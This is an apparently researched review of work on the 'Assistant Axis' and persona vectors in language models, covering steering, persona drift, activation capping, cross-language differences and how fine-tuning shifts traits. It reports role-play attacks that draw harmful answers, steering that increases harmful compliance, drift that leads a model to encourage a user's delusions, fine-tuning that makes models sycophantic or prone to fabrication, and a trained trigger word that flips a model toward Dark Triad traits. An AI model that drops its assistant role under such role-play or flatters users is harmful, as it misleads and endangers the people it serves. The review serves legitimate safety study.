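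The Assistant Axis is the average default activation minus the average of the vectors for full role-play. In the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model.

Part of this agreement may come from replies that were only partly in character. Qwen's 463 vectors came from at most 275 roles, so at least 188 roles contributed both a full and a partial vector. If the partial replies often mention being an AI, the analysis already contains many contrasts between an assistant and a character. Repeating the analysis with only the full vectors would show how much the partial ones contribute to the agreement.

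Steering along the axis confirmed that it affects role-play. Unsteered Qwen, prompted to act as an economist, named Alibaba as its developer. When steered away from the assistant end, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that assigned the model a harmful character.

A model playing a character may retain much of the assistant persona. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma 3 4B as itself, as one of four personas (including a janitor and a dog) and as the narrator of a story. Features that promote assistant-like behaviour stayed partly active in the personas, but disappeared in the middle and late layers when the model narrated a story. This fits an axis on which the personas fall between the assistant and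 the narrator, though the finding rests on only 15 features across three layers.

### Is the axis already present in base models?

To find where the axis comes from, *The Assistant Axis* took it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the assistant end made the speaker more often a therapist or consultant, and less often someone with a religious or spiritual purpose. The direction therefore already had a meaning before post-training, though it was associated with helpful people rather than AI systems.

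The same component analysis was also run on base Gemma as it processed the replies that tuned Gemma had written in character. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the tuned model's. The vectors for individual roles were almost identical to the tuned model's, with cosines above 0.99.

The component result is stronger evidence than the role-vector result because the component analysis first removes what the average activations have in common. Average activations usually share a large part unrelated to the role. If that part is ten times as long as the part specific to each role, two role vectors have a cosine of 0.99 even when their role-specific parts are at right angles.

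Because both versions of Gemma read the same text, this experiment tests how they represent characters, not which characters they would produce. It suggests that post-training changes which character Gemma produces much more than how it represents characters.

### Conversations that move the model away from the assistant

A post-trained model can still move away from the assistant end during a conversation. In one experiment, other language models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three target models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

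The paper calls this persona drift, but a reply's position on the axis depends mainly on the user's latest message rather than on movement that builds up gradually. The content of that message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation brought the model back, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience drew it away. A conversation can still drift steadily if each message is a little more intense than the last.

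The researchers put Qwen in a role for one turn, then asked a harmful question. The first reply's distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers, at 0.39 to 0.52. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful answers, but distance alone didn't determine the rate. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

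### Capping the activations

Steering adds the same vector whether or not the model has drifted. Activation capping, the method proposed in *The Assistant Axis*, intervenes only when the projection onto the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3, the projection of h onto v is 2. This is 1 below the threshold, so capping adds one unit of v and gives (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is 3. If τ were 1, capping would leave h unchanged.

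The researchers set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the projections from 912,000 replies, close to the assistant's average. They capped activations in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the role-play attacks fell by nearly 60 per cent, while scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence barely changed. In replayed conversations, Qwen with capping stopped encouraging a simulated user's delusions, and Llama with capping detected signs of distress that it had missed without capping.

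The attacks succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time without capping, so a 60 per cent reduction would still leave a success rate of about 26 to 35 per cent. The researchers also seem to have chosen the layers and threshold on the same attacks and ability tests that they report, which makes the result somewhat optimistic. The replayed conversations are a separate check, but there are only a few.

### How does the axis relate to the Big Five?

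*The Assistant Axis* uses Big Five terms in two places, both times to describe other results. One is the experiment with base models, where a judge sorted the traits in completions of "I would describe myself as". Steering toward the assistant end of the axis made words for agreeableness more common in both Gemma and Llama. It also made words for extraversion and neuroticism less common in Gemma, and words for openness less common in Llama. The categories were loose, since "stubborn" counted as neuroticism.

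A second version of the component analysis used 240 traits instead of roles. Its first component ran from "calm", "methodical" and "conscientious" to "mercurial" and "edgy" in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama it ran from "diplomatic" and "supportive" to "petty" and "bitter", and the researchers labelled it agreeable to antagonistic. The component therefore looks much like stability, one of the Big Two, but also like general desirability, because nearly every word at the assistant end is positive.

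Neither result gives the angle between the axis and a set of Big Five directions. To measure it, researchers would extract all five directions from the same model and layer, then calculate each one's cosine with the axis. The texts used to extract the directions would need to avoid any mention of the speaker being an AI, because otherwise the directions could pick up the assistant's way of talking about itself.

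### The assistant in other languages

The assistant axis in Qwen3 32B differs between languages, which suggests that post-training did not create a single assistant. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted the axis in 31 languages, using 30 roles and 50 questions in each. The cosine with the English axis averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.38 in Swahili to 0.91 in Spanish.

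Sampling error explains little of the difference. Two separate extractions had a cosine similarity to each other of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili. Correcting for sampling error raises the Swahili figure only from 0.38 to about 0.41.

Languages with more text on the web had axes closer to the English one, with an average cosine of 0.85 for high-resource languages, 0.78 for medium-resource ones and 0.58 for low-resource ones. Chinese was an exception, at 0.62, although its assistant and characters were further apart than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may be partly defined by following rules, including those about politically sensitive subjects.

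Weaker role-play in low-resource languages may also contribute to the trend. Qwen stayed fully in character in 82 per cent of replies in high-resource languages but only 38 per cent in low-resource ones. The trend held whether the researchers used all the replies or only the successful ones, so the judge's selection isn't the cause. But even among replies that the judge accepted, a pirate played in Swahili may be less vivid than one played in English.

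In all 30 other languages, the default assistant fell below the threshold calibrated on English, so capping at that threshold would change even its ordinary replies. The Swahili assistant isn't necessarily closer to role-playing, though, because its projection onto the English axis also includes any constant difference between Swahili and English text.

The choice of axis affected steering much less than expected from the cosines. Across nine languages, steering toward the assistant cut harmful answers from 51 to 23 per cent. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant, using a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than using the English axis. The axes probably share the part that affects compliance with harmful requests, even where they differ in other ways.

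### Predicting how fine-tuning will change a model

Further training can unintentionally move an assistant along trait directions. In Anthropic's work on persona vectors, which used Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, training a model on wrong answers to maths problems made it more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to making things up.

Anthropic measured how strongly a set of training data activates each persona vector, and this predicted well, before training, which traits the data would produce. To test this on real conversations, the researchers selected samples by projection difference, an estimate of how much training on a sample would raise a trait. Models trained on samples with high values showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and models trained on samples with low values usually showed less.

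The result held after a language model removed samples that openly displayed the trait. The vectors flagged requests for romantic role-play as a source of sycophancy and answers to vague questions as a source of hallucination, though a person checking the data might well approve both. The main tests covered only three unwanted traits, so they don't show that the method would predict a change in extraversion or openness equally well.

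Persona vectors can also limit how far training shifts the model toward an unwanted trait. Subtracting the trait's vector after training reduced the trait but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training, to make learning the trait less necessary, also limited the shift, with little or no loss on a general knowledge test.

### Which traits does the assistant show by default?

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* tested 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100 in unsteered replies and at several steering strengths. A trait counts as natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and rises by no more than 10 points with steering. It counts as steerable if it starts below 70 and rises by at least 10. It counts as intractable if it starts below 70 and barely rises, or if the model doesn't produce the examples needed to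 extract a vector.

| Traits | Qwen: natural, steerable, intractable | gpt-oss: natural, steerable, intractable |
|---|---|---|
| 17 for therapists, such as empathy | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| 19 general, including the Big Five | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 4 (evil not counted) |
| 8 for primary school teachers, such as patience | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| 9 for agents, such as resourcefulness | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |

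The defaults are mostly traits that a developer would want. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the therapist traits desirable, including all six natural ones. Steering had its largest effects on exaggeration, rudeness, flattery and similar faults. The audit's examples suggest that agreeableness and conscientiousness are defaults in Qwen. Neuroticism was among the general traits that steering raised most.

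The researchers conclude that steering affects departures from the defaults but not the defaults themselves. Their design can't establish this, because they only pushed traits upward, and a trait that starts near the maximum score counts as natural however strongly the vector affects it. In gpt-oss, steering toward humour lowered the humour score by 27 points, but the audit still lists humour as natural. Pushing each default trait downward would show whether steering can change it.

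The unsteered score alone predicted 92.5 per cent of Qwen's labels and 88.5 per cent of gpt-oss's, so the labels mainly reflect how the assistant behaves. They don't show how it came to behave that way, because the audit didn't include a base model. Han and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models in *The Personality Illusion* and found that tuning made questionnaire answers more stable.

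### Further training on different kinds of text

Training on ordinary text might also change a model's personality, even when the text contains no examples of how an assistant should behave. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on 11 mixtures of text, including court documents, classic literature and programming forums. Each version was trained on about 69 million tokens, then answered a questionnaire of about 1,000 Big Five items on a scale from 1 to 5.

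| Trait | Original model | Lowest version | Highest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 2.77 (legal) | 3.27 (health) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 2.93 (literature and Wikipedia) | 3.46 (health) |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 2.91 (two technical mixtures) | 3.16 (literature; health) |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 2.86 (legal) | 3.14 (mathematics) |
| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.75 (literature) | 3.15 (health) |

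Wang and colleagues' personality scores look much like random answers, which weakens their conclusion that experience shapes a model's personality. Someone choosing numbers from 1 to 5 at random would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The original model's averages are between 3.07 and 3.33, and its standard deviations are between 1.32 and 1.44. With about 200 items per trait, chance alone would often produce differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between versions of the model.

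Some changes are larger, such as the drop in extraversion, which was 0.17 to 0.42 points across all 11 versions. Because extraversion fell after training on every kind of text, the drop can't come from what distinguishes court documents from novels. It could come from the extra training itself, or from a small change in which numbers the model tends to output.

The paper also claims that commands in the training text increase extraversion, but its figures don't fit this well. The mathematics mixture had by far the most commands, yet its extraversion score of 2.99 was slightly below the average of the 11 versions.

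### One dimension or several?

The clearest dimension in these experiments runs from the assistant to characters unlike it, and is the model's own rather than one of the Big Five. It appears in three model families, and the default assistant lies near one end. Calm, conscientious and agreeable traits tend to go with the assistant end, so moving toward it should also change Big Five scores, even if post-training never acted on the Big Five separately.

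Training's effects span more than one dimension. In OLMo, imitation training weakened the effect of steering toward impoliteness, while preference training weakened the effect of steering toward evil and sycophancy. Steering base models also changed different Big Five words in Gemma than in Llama.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports another exception, in a model that had seen unsafe text in training and had learned to associate an invented word with unsafe behaviour. With that word in the system prompt, all three Dark Triad scores rose from low to near the maximum. Agreeableness and conscientiousness fell and neuroticism rose, as they would in a shift from good to bad. Extraversion also rose, although such a shift should have lowered it.

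The Assistant Axis also can't measure how far training moved the model, because it compares two ways of speaking in the same trained model. A direct test would calculate the shift from the base model to the assistant, both on the same text and on each model's own replies, and measure how much of it the five trait directions explain. If the directions were at right angles and the shift had cosines of 0.5 with conscientiousness, 0.3 with agreeableness and 0 with the rest, they would explain 0.25 + 0.09, or 34 per cent, of its squared length. Five random directions in Llama 3.3 70B would explain about 0.06 per cent, and almost any real directions would explain more. A fairer comparison would use directions for features such as formality, reply length and mentions of being an AI.
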